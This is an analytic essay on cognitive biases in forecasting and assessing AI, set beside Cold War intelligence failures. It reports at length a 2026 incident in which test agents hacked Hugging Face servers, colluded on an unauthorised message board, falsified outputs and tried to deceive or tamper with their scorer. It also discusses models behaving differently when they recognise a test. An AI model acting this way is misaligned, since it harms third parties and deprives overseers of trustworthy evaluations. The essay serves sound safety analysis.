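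In *Understanding and Mitigating the Long-Term Risks of AI Operationalization*, a paper from the US National Intelligence University, Bailey (2023) calls the habit of treating a model as a person "anthropomorphic bias". He argues that people can predict one another because they share an evolved psychology. The gap between Einstein and a village idiot looks large to us but is tiny compared with the range of all possible minds. AI systems belong to a still larger set that Bailey calls optimizers, which push towards certain outcomes under given constraints. This set includes natural selection, which has no mind. Bailey concludes that we cannot use human experience to predict how an AI system will behave. He also denies that such a system can have a motive separate from its capability.

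In August 2026, three investigators asked why an AI agent did something and got a useful answer, although the question makes no sense if he is right about motives. They could do this because current models write out their reasoning as they work, in a text called the chain of thought. A "motive" can then mean the reason stated for an action in the agent's chain of thought, without implying that the agent feels or desires anything.

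### What the Hugging Face agents were after

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing agents on ExploitGym, a set of cybersecurity problems, when hundreds of the agents joined an attack on the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The agents had to obtain hidden codes called flags to prove they had solved a problem, and some problems were impossible. Anyone who compares the agents to students cheating in an exam would guess that they wanted to steal the answers.

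*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), by two investigators from METR and one from Redwood Research, reached a different conclusion. Greenblatt (2026), in a summary with the same title, explains that the agents had found a general method of cheating within hours and could already produce flags, but were worried that the automatic scorer might notice. Agents most often said they joined the attack to learn how the scorer worked, so that they could trick it or tamper with it. Others were looking for solutions to particular tasks, or for login credentials and computing resources that the agents could share.

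Agents had read the research paper on ExploitGym and wrongly inferred that the scorer would fail them if they had obviously cheated. They therefore did not meet Kent's condition that the subject must be well informed. An assessor who knew how the scorer worked would have seen no need for such an elaborate effort to deceive it, and so might not have expected one. The analysts of 1962 made much the same mistake when they assumed Moscow knew what they knew about American opinion.

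The agents' motive also affects the remedy. If they had wanted the answers, OpenAI could have stopped this from happening again by guarding the answers better. But agents that are unsure how a scorer will judge them have a reason to investigate the scorer even if the answers are well hidden. Any test with an undisclosed scoring method might give them the same reason.

The investigators found that agents rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans, even though they went to some trouble to hide their cheating. A suspicious assessor would probably have assumed the opposite, since a person who falsifies records usually means to deceive other people. The finding is somewhat reassuring about the agents' intentions but less so about the records, because a transcript altered to fool a scorer can mislead a human reader just as well. Agents had deliberately produced false outputs in more than 7 per cent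 of the transcripts, although those the investigators saw were simple trials and easy to notice.

### How far the evidence on motive can be trusted

The investigators spent six days at OpenAI and received about 1,300 transcripts, nearly all from a single week. They had far more direct evidence of the agents' reasoning than Kent had of Khrushchev's. But a chain of thought is the agent's own account, and it may leave out what caused the action. The finding that agents most often joined the attack to learn about the scorer is therefore best read as describing their stated reasons.

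The investigators could not read all the material themselves. According to Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026), they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had taken part in the attack. Greenblatt estimates that it accounted for roughly 5 per cent of the activity and an unreleased internal model for most of the rest. The investigators did not notice GPT-5.6 Sol lying in its analysis, but wrote that "we are not confident we would have detected it if it occurred." Greenblatt had no strong reason to expect sabotage this time, but thinks future investigators probably will have one.

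According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants later investigations to go deeper. It thinks they should establish, among other things, whether an agent would have done something worse in other circumstances and whether particular training runs had reinforced the misbehaviour. Such an investigation could take weeks or months. The first question matters most for prediction, but transcripts of a single incident cannot answer it. Investigators would have to run the model again under changed conditions.

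The agents did not all behave alike. *Brief independent investigation* includes the reasoning of one agent that called the activity malicious and decided not to take part. Most of the activity came from copies of a single model, so an assessor who had watched only this agent could have badly misjudged how the rest would behave. One interview with a person tells you something about how they will behave next week, but a model's behaviour may vary so much between runs that one reassuring conversation is very weak evidence of what it will do in another.

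### When a model recognises a test

Pre-deployment evaluation relies on the inference that if a model behaves well in tests, it will behave well in use. Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, weakens this inference because the model may behave differently in tests than in use.

In September 2025, Apollo Research and OpenAI reported that the rate at which a model showed awareness of being tested rose from 2 per cent to 20.6 per cent in one experimental training run. They also found evidence that believing they were in a test led models to take fewer covert actions. Such tests usually detect awareness from what the model writes in its chain of thought. A model might recognise a test without mentioning it, so the true rate could be higher.

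Suppose a model breaks a rule in 10 per cent of cases when it does not suspect a test, and never when it does. If it suspects a test in 20.6 per cent of test runs, the testers will see it break the rule in about 8 per cent of runs (0.794 × 10), which is close enough to the truth for most purposes. But if a later version suspects a test in 90 per cent of runs, the testers will see a rate of only 1 per cent. They might report that the model had become eight times safer, although its behaviour outside tests had not changed.

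Discarding the runs in which the model mentions a test is not enough to correct for this, because the model may have recognised the test in other runs without saying so. The remaining runs may also be unusual in other ways, such as having easier tasks. Comparing tests with records of real use is a better check, but it depends on the developer sharing those records.

Knowing about a test can also make a model behave worse, though it might make a person behave better. The Hugging Face agents knew that a scorer would judge them, and many joined the attack for that reason. The same model might not have done anything similar in ordinary use, where there was no scorer. Evaluation awareness can therefore lead to a false alarm as well as a miss, and an assessor who knows only that the model recognised the test cannot tell which way the result is wrong.

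### Tasks that are hard for people

Assessors also tend to assume that whatever is hard for people is hard for models. The roboticist Hans Moravec pointed out in 1988 that it was easier to make computers match adults at intelligence tests or board games than to make them match a one-year-old at perceiving and moving. The assumption persists because it is built into how we judge one another. A person who can answer difficult medical exam questions can almost certainly also read a chart and notice when a patient is confused, because people acquire these abilities together, but a model may acquire some of them without the others. An assessor can therefore credit a model with skills it lacks because it scored well on an exam, or dismiss a skill it has because it made a silly mistake.

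The attack on Hugging Face showed the second danger. One agent set up an unauthorised message board, and within a few hours more than 50 others were posting on it. About 1,200 eventually used it. The agents were separate copies of very similar systems, and they seem to have needed little persuasion to cooperate. An assessor thinking of people might have considered collusion on this scale a remote risk, because human conspirators must find and trust one another, and among more than a thousand of them someone is likely to talk.

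At the same time, the agents misunderstood the scorer they were working hard to deceive. AI performance was just as uneven in the investigation itself. GPT-5.6 Sol could get through an amount of material that would have been "completely infeasible" for three people to analyse by hand in the time available, yet the investigators found such agents unreliable at this kind of work. Either a yes or a no to whether the model is "as good as" a human investigator would have been misleading. An assessor needs to test the particular tasks that matter for a danger, including those that seem too easy or too hard to be worth testing.

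### Rivals that build in another way

Mirror-imaging of rival states and companies most resembles the mistakes over Cuba and India. An assessor may assume that a rival wants the same things from AI or will build it by the same methods. The release of DeepSeek's R1 model on 20 January 2025 is a good test of both assumptions. R1 came from a Chinese company and performed about as well as OpenAI's best publicly available reasoning model, which shocked the US policymakers who had thought China incapable of this. Langan Riekhof and Lin group the case with the 1957 Soviet launch of Sputnik, the first satellite, which surprised Americans because they considered the Soviet Union backward.

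The belief that China was behind was partly mirror-imaging, even though people who think a rival is backward assume that it is unlike them. The belief depended in part on a view of how to build a frontier model. The leading American companies used very large numbers of the most advanced chips, which the US government did not allow Chinese companies to buy. If there was no other way to build such a model, China could not build one.

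DeepSeek had worked around the restriction. Its technical report on V3, the model underlying R1, describes training on 2,048 chips of a type that Nvidia had made for the Chinese market with slower connections between chips. To get more from them, DeepSeek used a design that activates only 37 billion of the model's 671 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) for each word or word fragment it processes. The company also let anyone download R1, while the leading American companies mostly sold access to their models. An assessor who expected every developer to follow the American business model would have got this wrong too.

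The case is weaker evidence about goals. DeepSeek's decision to give R1 away shows that it did not seek revenue in the same way as OpenAI, but it is little evidence of what the Chinese government wants from AI. Inattention also explains part of the surprise. The Soviet Union hid its missiles in Cuba, but DeepSeek had published V3 and its methods in December 2024, so foreign specialists could have seen much of what was coming.

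Some observers then exaggerated in the other direction. DeepSeek estimated that V3's final training run cost about 5.6 million dollars, a figure that excluded earlier research and experiments. Commentators compared it with the whole budgets of American companies, which made DeepSeek look far cheaper than it was. A government that relied on this comparison might have concluded that access to advanced chips no longer mattered.

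### The case for human analogies

Bailey's advice not to extrapolate from people has a serious weakness. Developers train models on a vast amount of human writing, including arguments, excuses and plans, and then train them further to respond in ways that people approve of. The set of possible minds may be enormous, but a model produced this way is not a random draw from it and may well resemble people more than most possible minds do. Assessors will often be able to predict its behaviour by asking what a person would do. If they refuse to ask, they have little else to go on, because nobody can yet read most of a model's behaviour directly from its parameters.

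The Hugging Face transcripts support this objection. Agents wrote about obligations to the "collective", and some deliberately accepted failure at their own task so that others could learn from it. People can easily follow this reasoning. The agent that refused to join gave a reason a conscientious employee might give. Even the main finding on motive resembles the familiar case of a student who has the answers but worries about how the examiner will detect cheating.

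But that comparison is much easier to choose after reading the transcripts. Beforehand, one could equally have imagined a burglar looking for valuables, a soldier obeying orders, or an honest employee reporting that the task was impossible, and each would have led to a different prediction. Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* is by one of the investigators, who specializes in these risks and had not expected what she found. Training by reward also makes human comparisons less reliable, because it can strengthen the pursuit of a high score well beyond what is common in people.

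The objection is a good reason not to ban human analogies, but it does not justify trusting any particular one. The imitation Kremlin officials whom Kent mocked had the same problem, because they reasoned like communists but not like Khrushchev. AI assessors have an advantage over Kent because they can put a model through the same situation many times and change one thing. If the agents attacked Hugging Face because they were unsure about the scorer, telling them clearly how it works should make such attacks rarer, but it should make little difference if they wanted the answers. An assessor who writes down the expected result before running the test will find out whether the analogy was any good without waiting for the next incident.

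## Expecting AI progress to continue as before

Running a model through the same situation many times helps an assessor predict how it will behave. Governments also have to plan for models that nobody has built yet, and they usually start from what they can see now. This exposes them to continuity bias, the tendency to overestimate how likely the present state or rate of change is to persist.

Forecasters who expect AI to stay at its current level make different mistakes from those who expect it to keep improving at its current rate. In 2020 OpenAI's language model GPT-3 struggled to multiply three-digit numbers. Five years later, as Negele, Juijn and colleagues (2025) note in *Europe and the Geopolitics of AGI*, models performed at gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school pupils. A forecaster in 2020 who expected no further progress would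 have ruled this out, while one who expected progress to continue at its earlier rate would have thought it possible, but perhaps much later.

Expecting a constant rate of progress is the more reasonable assumption, but it makes forecasts too low if progress speeds up and too high if it slows down. A forecaster who wrongly predicts a breakthrough may therefore have the same bias as one who wrongly rules it out.

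### The first Soviet atomic bomb

On 20 September 1949, CIA analysts issued a paper giving mid-1953 as the most probable date for the first Soviet atomic bomb. The Soviet Union had already tested one on 29 August. On 3 September, an American aircraft had picked up radioactive traces of the explosion, and President Truman announced the test on 23 September. Burr (2009) attributes the error to the analysts' distance from scientific intelligence work.

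Steury (2005), in *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb*, traces how analysts arrived at the date. In October 1946, with very little evidence, they expected a Soviet bomb between 1950 and 1953, and warned that an estimate looking ten years ahead was "at best educated guesswork". Their estimate then became more precise but less accurate as they moved towards the later end of that range. In July 1948 the CIA's director, Roscoe Hillenkoetter, told Truman in his *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project* that mid-1950 was the earliest date remotely possible and mid-1953 the most probable.

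The analysts used the American bomb project as a timetable. In June 1947 they believed the Soviet Union had at most a small pilot reactor, like the one the United States had first operated in December 1942. The Americans had needed another 31 months to test a bomb. Adding 31 months to June 1947 gives January 1950, which the analysts named as the "absolute lower limit" if the Soviet programme moved as fast as the American one. The Soviet test came four months before this limit.

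The analysts had misjudged the Soviet programme's starting point. Pre-war geological surveys indicated that the Soviet Union had little usable uranium, and the analysts trusted them over newer evidence. A source at a chemical plant in Bitterfeld, in the Soviet zone of Germany, reported that it was sending the Soviet Union 30 tons of distilled calcium a month, when the whole United States produced 3 to 5 tons a year. Calcium that pure could be used to extract uranium metal from ore, and no other use required so much. The shipments implied that Soviet plants could produce up to 60 tons of uranium metal a month. The analysts made this calculation and saw that it pointed to a large programme, but they dismissed it because the known uranium reserves could not support one.

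The American timetable was also the wrong guide to how fast the Soviet Union could build a bomb. Soviet scientists could draw on published American research and German specialists, and unlike the Americans before them, they knew that a bomb could work. They also had spies, who according to Burr saved them a year or two.

Continuity bias is only part of the explanation. The CIA office responsible wrote about 80 estimates between 1946 and 1949, none specifically about the Soviet bomb. Steury suggests that the office was preoccupied with Berlin and Italy, and that analysts trained as scientists may have distrusted reports from secret sources. But these explanations account better for why the calcium reports were neglected than for why the American project was used as a timetable for the Soviet one.

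Hillenkoetter told Congress that the error was only "a few months". The estimate contained two dates, mid-1950 and mid-1953, and he used the earlier one, which made the error look smaller. The committee chairman then read out the later date. Anyone who grades an AI forecast will face the same problem unless the forecaster has said beforehand which date counts.

An assessor who uses the leader's progress in AI to estimate how long a follower will take risks repeating the mistake of 1947. The follower already knows that the result is possible and can often read how it was achieved. DeepSeek had both advantages when it built R1.

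### What governments expected between 2016 and 2025

In October 2016 a committee of the US National Science and Technology Council published a White House report, *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence*. The committee believed the consensus among private-sector experts was that general AI would not arrive "for at least decades", and it shared that view. General AI here means a system at least as capable as a person across all cognitive tasks. The committee concluded that long-term worries about superintelligent AI should have little effect on current policy.

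The committee had respectable reasons. Decades of attempts to build general AI by extending narrower systems had made little progress. In 1957 the AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted that computers would beat people at chess within ten years, but it took forty. The committee also cited a review of 95 predictions made since 1950, most of which put general AI about 20 years away, regardless of when they were made.

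But its own report contained signs that progress was speeding up. On a test of image recognition, the best system's error rate had fallen from 26 per cent in 2011 to 3.5 per cent in 2015, which had surprised experts. The committee also mentioned a survey in which half the respondents thought general AI was at least 50 per cent likely by 2040. When it asked researchers how a government might notice general AI approaching, some suggested looking for a single method that could do work that had previously required several. Six years later OpenAI released ChatGPT, which could translate, write computer programs and answer questions on almost any subject.

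This does not prove the forecast wrong, because if "at least decades" means two decades or more, it cannot be proved wrong before 2036. The policy conclusion is easier to criticise. The committee argued that the government should do almost the same things whether or not the fears were justified, so the date hardly mattered. That may be true of research on security and privacy, but it is less true of measures that take years to prepare, such as a legal power to inspect models before release, which American testers still lack.

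Official documents from 2021 are less specific. In *Global Trends 2040*, published that March, the National Intelligence Council expected AI to reach almost every part of life over the following two decades and treated general AI as a possibility for later. Much of this may prove right. But a minister reading the report could not have learned that the public would be using a general-purpose AI system within two years.

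The US National Security Commission on AI wanted the intelligence agencies to be "AI-ready" by 2025, with software processing all available data before human analysts saw it, according to a summary of *AI and the Future of National Intelligence*, a chapter of its 2021 report. The commission pictured AI mainly as a tool for sifting data and finding patterns, and the chapter gives no date for anything more general. The commission also urged the agencies to collect more technical intelligence about rivals. Even so, DeepSeek's R1 shocked Washington in January 2025.

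The British government's *National AI Strategy*, from September 2021, shows that an official document can acknowledge a possibility without predicting when it will happen. The government wrote that it took seriously the long-term risk from general AI whose goals do not match people's. Two years later it hosted the first international summit on AI safety and founded the institute that became UK AISI.

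At a budget conference in May 2025, European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen said that when the EU negotiated its current budget, "we thought AI would only approach human reasoning around 2050", but that the Commission now expected this in 2026. Officials designed that budget in 2019 and 2020, according to the text of the speech republished by EACCNY, a transatlantic chamber of commerce. The expected date therefore moved about 24 years earlier in roughly five years.

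She cited no earlier forecast, so it is unclear who had expected 2050. The evidence for the new date was also weak. When asked for it, the Commission pointed to statements by the heads of AI companies, and in November 2025 a group of scientists called on her to retract the claim. The Commission may have replaced a forecast that was too slow with one from people who have an interest in predicting fast progress.

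Her prediction is also too vague to grade. By September 2026 the best systems were completing AI research tasks that take human experts hours to days, according to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026). They also failed some debugging tasks that experienced researchers could solve. People could cite these results to argue either that AI had approached human reasoning or that it had not.

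### The moving dates in surveys of researchers

Researchers have given dates more often than governments have. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reported a survey from 2012 and 2013 in which the median respondent gave high-level machine intelligence an even chance of arriving around 2040 to 2050, and a 90 per cent chance by 2075.

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, has since run four rounds of a larger survey. The survey defines high-level machine intelligence as the point at which unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. In 2016, respondents gave this an even chance by 2061. They were also asked when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply. The table shows the dates for an even chance. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) gives the figures for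 2022 and 2023, and *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (Portfolio, 2026), a Hungarian newspaper article, gives those for 2024.

| Year of survey | Every task | Every occupation |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 |

Between 2016 and 2022, the predicted date for AI to do every task moved by only one year, although GPT-3 appeared in that period. Over the next year, after the release of ChatGPT, it moved by 13 years. The respondents seem to have reacted more to a widely discussed product than to the research behind it, though they were better placed than most people to follow that research.

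A good forecaster's revisions should be unpredictable, because anyone who can foresee a revision should make it straight away. Revisions to a later date should therefore be about as common as revisions to an earlier one. The AI Impacts date moved earlier three times in a row, which would happen one time in eight if each direction were equally likely. This is weak evidence of a bias towards expecting slow progress.

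No single date should be given much weight. The two columns of the table are more than 50 years apart, although a machine that can do every task should be able to do nearly every occupation. In 2023, respondents asked to name a year for a given probability put high-level machine intelligence 17 years away, while the answers of those asked for the probability for a given year implied 34 years. Respondents whose first degree was from Asia expected it 11 years earlier than the rest. More than a decade before, Müller and Bostrom's respondents had given dates close to the newest one.

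The respondents' views on particular tasks also changed much less than their headline forecast. The 2022 and 2023 rounds included the same 32 tasks, such as folding laundry or writing a hit song. On average the expected dates moved only one year earlier, and for 11 of the tasks they moved later. Respondents may have changed their minds more about what progress would amount to than about the progress itself.

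The newest round also has a coverage problem. AI Impacts invited researchers who had published at six leading venues, and about 10 per cent responded. A low response rate does not necessarily distort the result, and the survey team found in 2023 that most groups had responded at similar rates. But frontier developers now publish less at these venues, so the survey probably includes too few people who have seen unreleased models. These people would know more, but they also have stronger reasons to believe in their employers' plans.

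### Forecasts that somebody could check

Nobody can check a forecast for 2042 yet, but forecasts of test scores can be checked within a few years. In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher at Berkeley, commissioned professional forecasters to predict results on four benchmarks, or standard tests for AI. One of them, MATH, consists of problems from school mathematics competitions. The best model at the time solved 6.9 per cent of them. The forecasters' median prediction for June 2022 was 12.7 per cent, and they did not expect models to reach about 52 per cent until 2025. In June 2022 a Google model called Minerva scored 50.3 per cent.

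These forecasters predicted that the best score would nearly double in a year, but it rose sevenfold. Steinhardt found that progress on another benchmark, which measures how well image recognition withstands deliberate tampering with the images, was slower than forecast.

The Forecasting Research Institute ran a larger exercise in 2022. Its participants included 89 "superforecasters", people with an excellent record in earlier tournaments, and 80 experts on the risks in question. The superforecasters gave a 2.3 per cent probability that an AI system would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the AI experts gave 8.6 per cent. OpenAI and Google DeepMind both announced gold-medal scores in July 2025. Across four AI benchmarks, including this one, the superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7 per cent to the outcomes that occurred, and the experts 24.6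 per cent.

One such surprise would not prove much, since an event with a probability of 2.3 per cent should happen about once in 43 cases. Four are more worrying, but they shared a cause, the rapid improvement of language models. Under the formula for dependent reports, a correlation of 0.8 between the errors would make the four misses count as only roughly 1.2 independent ones (4/3.4).

The institute has since set up a standing panel of AI experts, who could learn from these results. The panel's median forecast for a hard coding benchmark in 2026 was 14 per cent, but models have scored 33 per cent. The problem sets may differ, so easier problems may explain some of the gap. If most of it is real, the experts were still underestimating progress after several years of being told that their expectations were too low.

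### Projecting METR's task horizon

METR publishes a measurement that makes the effect of the assumed rate easy to see. METR times skilled people on a range of tasks, mostly in software, and tests a model on the same tasks. It then estimates the model's task horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes half the time. A model with a one-hour horizon has an even chance of completing a task that would take a skilled person an hour, though the model itself may take more or less time.

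For a model released in February 2025, METR put the horizon at 60 minutes. If the horizon doubles every d months, then after t months it will be:

60 × 2^(t/d) minutes

METR found that AI models' time horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, but nearer every four months since 2024. A forecaster in early 2025 could have defended either figure. METR estimated a time horizon of about 12 hours for a model released in February 2026.

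| Assumption made in February 2025 | Projection for February 2026 | METR's later figure compared with it |
|---|---|---|
| The horizon stays the same | 60 minutes | 12 times as long |
| It doubles every seven months | About 200 minutes | 3.6 times as long |
| It doubles every four months | 480 minutes | 1.5 times as long |

Even assuming a doubling every seven months gave a result less than a third of METR's later figure. The choice between two doubling times, both taken from real data, changed the answer by a factor of 2.4 after one year and would change it by a factor of almost 6 after two.

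METR changed its method between the two measurements. In January 2026 it re-estimated its earlier figures on a larger set of tasks, and the 60-minute figure comes from those new estimates. It first estimated about 14.5 hours for the February 2026 model, but in March it corrected its statistical model, which lowered the values for recent models by up to 20 per cent. This difference is much too small to make the seven-month projection accurate.

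Chance is a bigger worry. METR had few tasks long enough to challenge the newer model, and the range around its first estimate was 6 to 98 hours. Even the low end, 360 minutes, is well above the seven-month projection of 200 minutes, so that projection was very probably too low. But the low end is below the four-month projection of 480 minutes, so that projection may have been right.

### Forecasts that ran ahead of events

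The best reason for forecasters to distrust projections of fast progress is the record of self-driving cars. In 2016 Lyft's president, John Zimmer, expected autonomous cars to provide most of the company's rides within five years. Ford promised a car without a steering wheel for ride services by 2021. In April 2019 Elon Musk said that Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis on the road the next year. Lyft sold its self-driving division in 2021, and Ford shut down its main self-driving partner in 2022. Waymo, Google's sister company, began offering driverless rides to the general public in 2020, but at first only in part of Phoenix, Arizona.

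The 2016 White House report explained why it would be hard to make self-driving cars as safe as human drivers. American drivers had about one fatal accident per 100 million miles, so a car that matched them would have to handle an enormous number of rare situations. A test fleet that drives a million miles without a fatal accident provides very little evidence that it is as safe, because human drivers would be expected to have only 0.01 fatal accidents over the same distance. Companies saw their cars improve quickly on ordinary roads and expected them to improve as quickly in rare situations, but progress slowed. Forecasters who extend a trend in benchmark scores also assume that progress will continue at the same rate.

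Geoffrey Hinton, who later won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, said in 2016 that people should stop training radiologists. He thought it was obvious that AI would outperform them within five years, though he allowed that it might take ten. Hospitals kept hiring radiologists, and the Mayo Clinic's radiology staff had grown by 55 per cent by 2025. Hinton told The New York Times that year that he had been thinking only of reading images, and that he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction. Radiologists also talk to patients, advise other doctors and take responsibility for the diagnosis. Forecasting when AI will master a skill is a different problem from forecasting when it will take over a job, as the two columns of the AI Impacts table also suggest.

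On Metaculus, a website that pools its users' forecasts, the expected date of "weakly general AI" was around 2040 at the start of 2022. After the release of GPT-4 in 2023 it was about 2026, and by July 2026 it had moved to August 2028. Forecasters who had been too slow before ChatGPT may have overreacted to it, but they have since reversed only about two years of a fourteen-year shift.

*AI 2027* gives critics a more detailed forecast to check. The former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published it in April 2025 as a month-by-month scenario in which AI systems take over AI research during 2027. In February 2026 they graded their predictions for 2025 and found that the measurable ones were coming true at very roughly 65 per cent of the predicted pace. At that pace, an event predicted 24 months ahead would take about 37. For example, they had expected the best model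 to score 85 per cent on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, in mid-2025, but it reached about 75.

The scenario was thus too fast, even though it predicted that score only a few months ahead. Its authors thought that most of their less measurable predictions were on schedule, but forecasters are poor judges of whether their own loosely worded predictions have come true. They deserve credit for publishing numbers that others could use to show they were wrong, since none of the official documents offered such numbers.

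### One bias or poor calibration

People have sometimes overestimated AI progress, as in the forecasts about self-driving cars and radiologists, but their errors do not look random. Since 2021, forecasters have mostly underestimated how quickly models would improve on written tests and in software. Most of the conspicuous forecasts that were too fast concerned the use of AI in the physical world or in professions with legal responsibilities. *AI 2027* is an exception, since its graded predictions were largely about software.

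The people making the forecasts differed too. Zimmer and Musk had a business to promote, and Hinton was making a provocative remark at a conference. The forecasts of slow progress came mainly from surveys and tournaments, where participants gave probabilities in private. Some of the contrast may therefore come from these differences and have little to do with the technology.

Selection bias makes the record of past predictions harder to interpret. People still quote Hinton's remark because it was wrong, and they forget thousands of unremarkable predictions. Steinhardt's four benchmarks and the survey's 32 tasks are better evidence because the questions were set before anyone knew the answers. On Steinhardt's benchmarks, the largest error was an underestimate of progress, but some forecasts overestimated it.

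Even a fixed set of benchmark questions exaggerates how much forecasters underestimate progress. A record score can't fall, so when the forecasters predicted 12.7 per cent on MATH and the record was 6.9, they could have been at most 5.8 points too high but up to 87.3 points too low. Question writers also tend to choose tests on which models still do badly and developers are working hard, and sudden jumps are most likely on those tests.

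Forecasters are well calibrated if their stated probabilities match how often the events happen, so about one in ten of the events they give a 10 per cent chance should occur. Calibration has been poor in both directions, since Steinhardt's forecasters and the car makers were all far too sure of how fast progress would be. There is also some evidence that forecasts of benchmark scores tend to predict progress that is too slow. Moving every forecast to an earlier date would correct this bias but make a forecast about hospitals worse.

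An agency assessing dangerous capabilities might reasonably lean towards earlier dates for attacks on computer networks but not for biological weapons. A network attack takes place entirely in software, where AI has tended to progress faster than forecast. Building a biological weapon also requires laboratory work, and a model's high score on written questions may be poor evidence of how much it could help with that work.

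### Whether the rate will change

There is a good case for planning on a steady trend. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) points out that model capability has improved predictably with computing power and data for six years, so institutions can prepare for the trend. Predictions that the trend was ending have a poor record. Critics said in 2022 that deep learning was reaching diminishing returns. Many said so again after GPT-5 was released in August 2025, but Negele and colleagues found that GPT-5 was on trend on several widely used measures. They thought frequent smaller releases had made the progress since GPT-4 harder to notice.

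But a steady trend needs steady growth in its inputs. Grace and colleagues asked researchers what would have happened if various inputs had grown only half as much over the previous decade. Respondents thought a smaller fall in the cost of computing would have slowed progress most. Data could also run short. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* cites a projection that developers will use up the stock of public human text between 2026 and 2032. Pessimists' past failures are weak evidence about this limit because nobody has reached it before.

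The strongest reason to expect acceleration is that AI systems now do much of the work of AI research. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) reports that by November 2026 Claude was writing more than 90 per cent of the code added to Anthropic's codebase. OpenAI's research staff were using 5.7 workdays of AI agent effort for every workday of their own. Anthropic has announced that it may soon meet its definition of "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI". If it does, a doubling time based on earlier years will be out of date.

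All three claims come from the companies, and measures of how much work AI does can mislead about speed. If writing code takes half the time of a research project and AI makes it ten times faster, the coding then takes 5 per cent of the project's original time. The other half takes as long as before, so the whole project goes only 1.8 times as fast. To judge whether progress has accelerated, an assessor needs to know how long whole projects take, which only the developers can measure at present.

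Assessors can give a range instead of choosing between these possibilities. The International AI Safety Report, for example, gives outcomes for 2030 that run from a slowdown to sharp acceleration. A range is more useful if readers can see which assumption produces each end. In February 2025, an assessor could have written that the task horizon would reach 200 minutes in a year at the long-run rate and 480 minutes at the recent rate, and that anything above 480 would suggest a faster trend. Readers could have checked this a year later without disputing what the author meant.

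They also need to know how old the evidence is. The latest AI Impacts survey came out in September 2026, but researchers answered it in December 2024. If the task horizon doubled every seven months, it grew eightfold in those 21 months, and the experts' published expectations predate all of that growth.

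## Overstating the threat: the bomber gap, the missile gap and Iraq

In the 1950s, US analysts had seen little of the Soviet bomber and missile forces, and their forecasts of the size of those forces were several times too high. In 2002, US analysts said Iraq had weapons it no longer possessed. These are cases of threat inflation, which means presenting a threat as larger, nearer or more certain than the evidence supports.

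The three errors arose in much the same way. Analysts had little direct evidence, so they worked out what the adversary could build and assumed it would. Some of the people involved stood to gain from an alarming estimate, and nobody could easily show that the weapons did not exist.

### From factory floor space to a bomber fleet

In July 1955, American attachés at a Moscow air show counted 28 new Soviet heavy bombers, called Bisons, flying past in three groups. Air Force analysts assumed the Soviet Union had about twice as many. According to the CIA's *The Riddle Inside the Enigma*, the Soviets had apparently flown the same ten aircraft past the stands several times.

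The air show seemed to confirm a calculation that analysts were already making. The journalist Fred Kaplan, in a chapter reprinted by Bird and Bird, in *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, describes its steps:

1. Analysts measured the floor space of the Moscow factory that built the Bison, using German aerial photographs from the Second World War.
2. They worked out how many bombers the factory could produce if it used that space efficiently and ran two shifts, and assumed that output would rise as workers gained experience.
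3. They assumed that the Soviet Union would open a second factory once the first reached its peak.

American analysts estimated that the Soviet Union would have about 500 long-range bombers by the early 1960s. American studies had also suggested that it would need about 500 to destroy the targets analysts thought it wanted to hit. The two figures seemed to support each other, but neither was based on evidence of what Soviet leaders had ordered.

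In March 1956 the agencies forecast that the Soviet Union would have 400 Bison bombers and 300 propeller-driven Bears by mid-1959. They believed that it then had about 40 Bisons and 35 Bears in service. Deep in the text, they admitted that they lacked "sufficient intelligence to estimate" the planned size of the force "with a confidence that satisfies us." The foreword gave a similar warning, but anyone could quote the numbers without either warning. The Soviet Union built fewer than 100 Bisons in all and kept about 100 Bears in service.

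CIA economists under Edward Proctor found the mistake by studying the numbers painted on the bombers' tails. They saw numbers ending in 10 to 14, 20 to 24 and 30 to 34, but never 15 to 19 or 25 to 29. The factory therefore seemed to build bombers in batches of five, although the Air Force's calculation required batches of ten. Manufacturing dates supported this, because about as much time had passed between bombers 22 and 24 as between 24 and 31, which left no time to build the six in between. The Air Force replied that the sample was too small.

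Photographs then strengthened the economists' case. The U-2, a high-altitude spy plane, began flying over the Soviet Union in the summer of 1956. The CIA's *The End of the Bomber Gap* reports that the July flights photographed nine long-range bomber bases and found no Bisons, although the Air Force had claimed that almost 100 existed. The White House used this evidence to refuse the Air Force extra bombers.

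Even so, official estimates remained too high until the end of 1957. Secrecy rules prevented many analysts from seeing the photographs, which covered only nine of the bases. Kaplan thinks the dispute ended only when the Soviet Union tested a long-range missile and launched Sputnik. Analysts could then lower their bomber estimates and still believe that Moscow was building a large force to attack the United States.

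### The forecast of 500 missiles

In November 1957 the agencies estimated that the Soviet Union could have 500 intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) ready by the end of 1962, or a year earlier if it hurried. In Kaplan's account, the Air Force had essentially kept the old figure and replaced "bombers" with "ICBMs". Khrushchev encouraged the belief by claiming in February 1959 that mass production had begun, and the CIA accepted this as fact in an assessment that June.

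In February 1960, the agencies approved an estimate that lowered their forecast somewhat. The table compares the estimate's ICBM launcher numbers with analysts' later count, as given in Bird and Bird.

| Date | Later count | Forecast of most agencies | Air Force forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-1960 | 4 | 35 | 35 |
| Mid-1961 | 4 | 140–200 | 185 |
| Mid-1962 | 38 | 250–350 | 385 |
| Mid-1963 | 91 | 350–450 | 640 |

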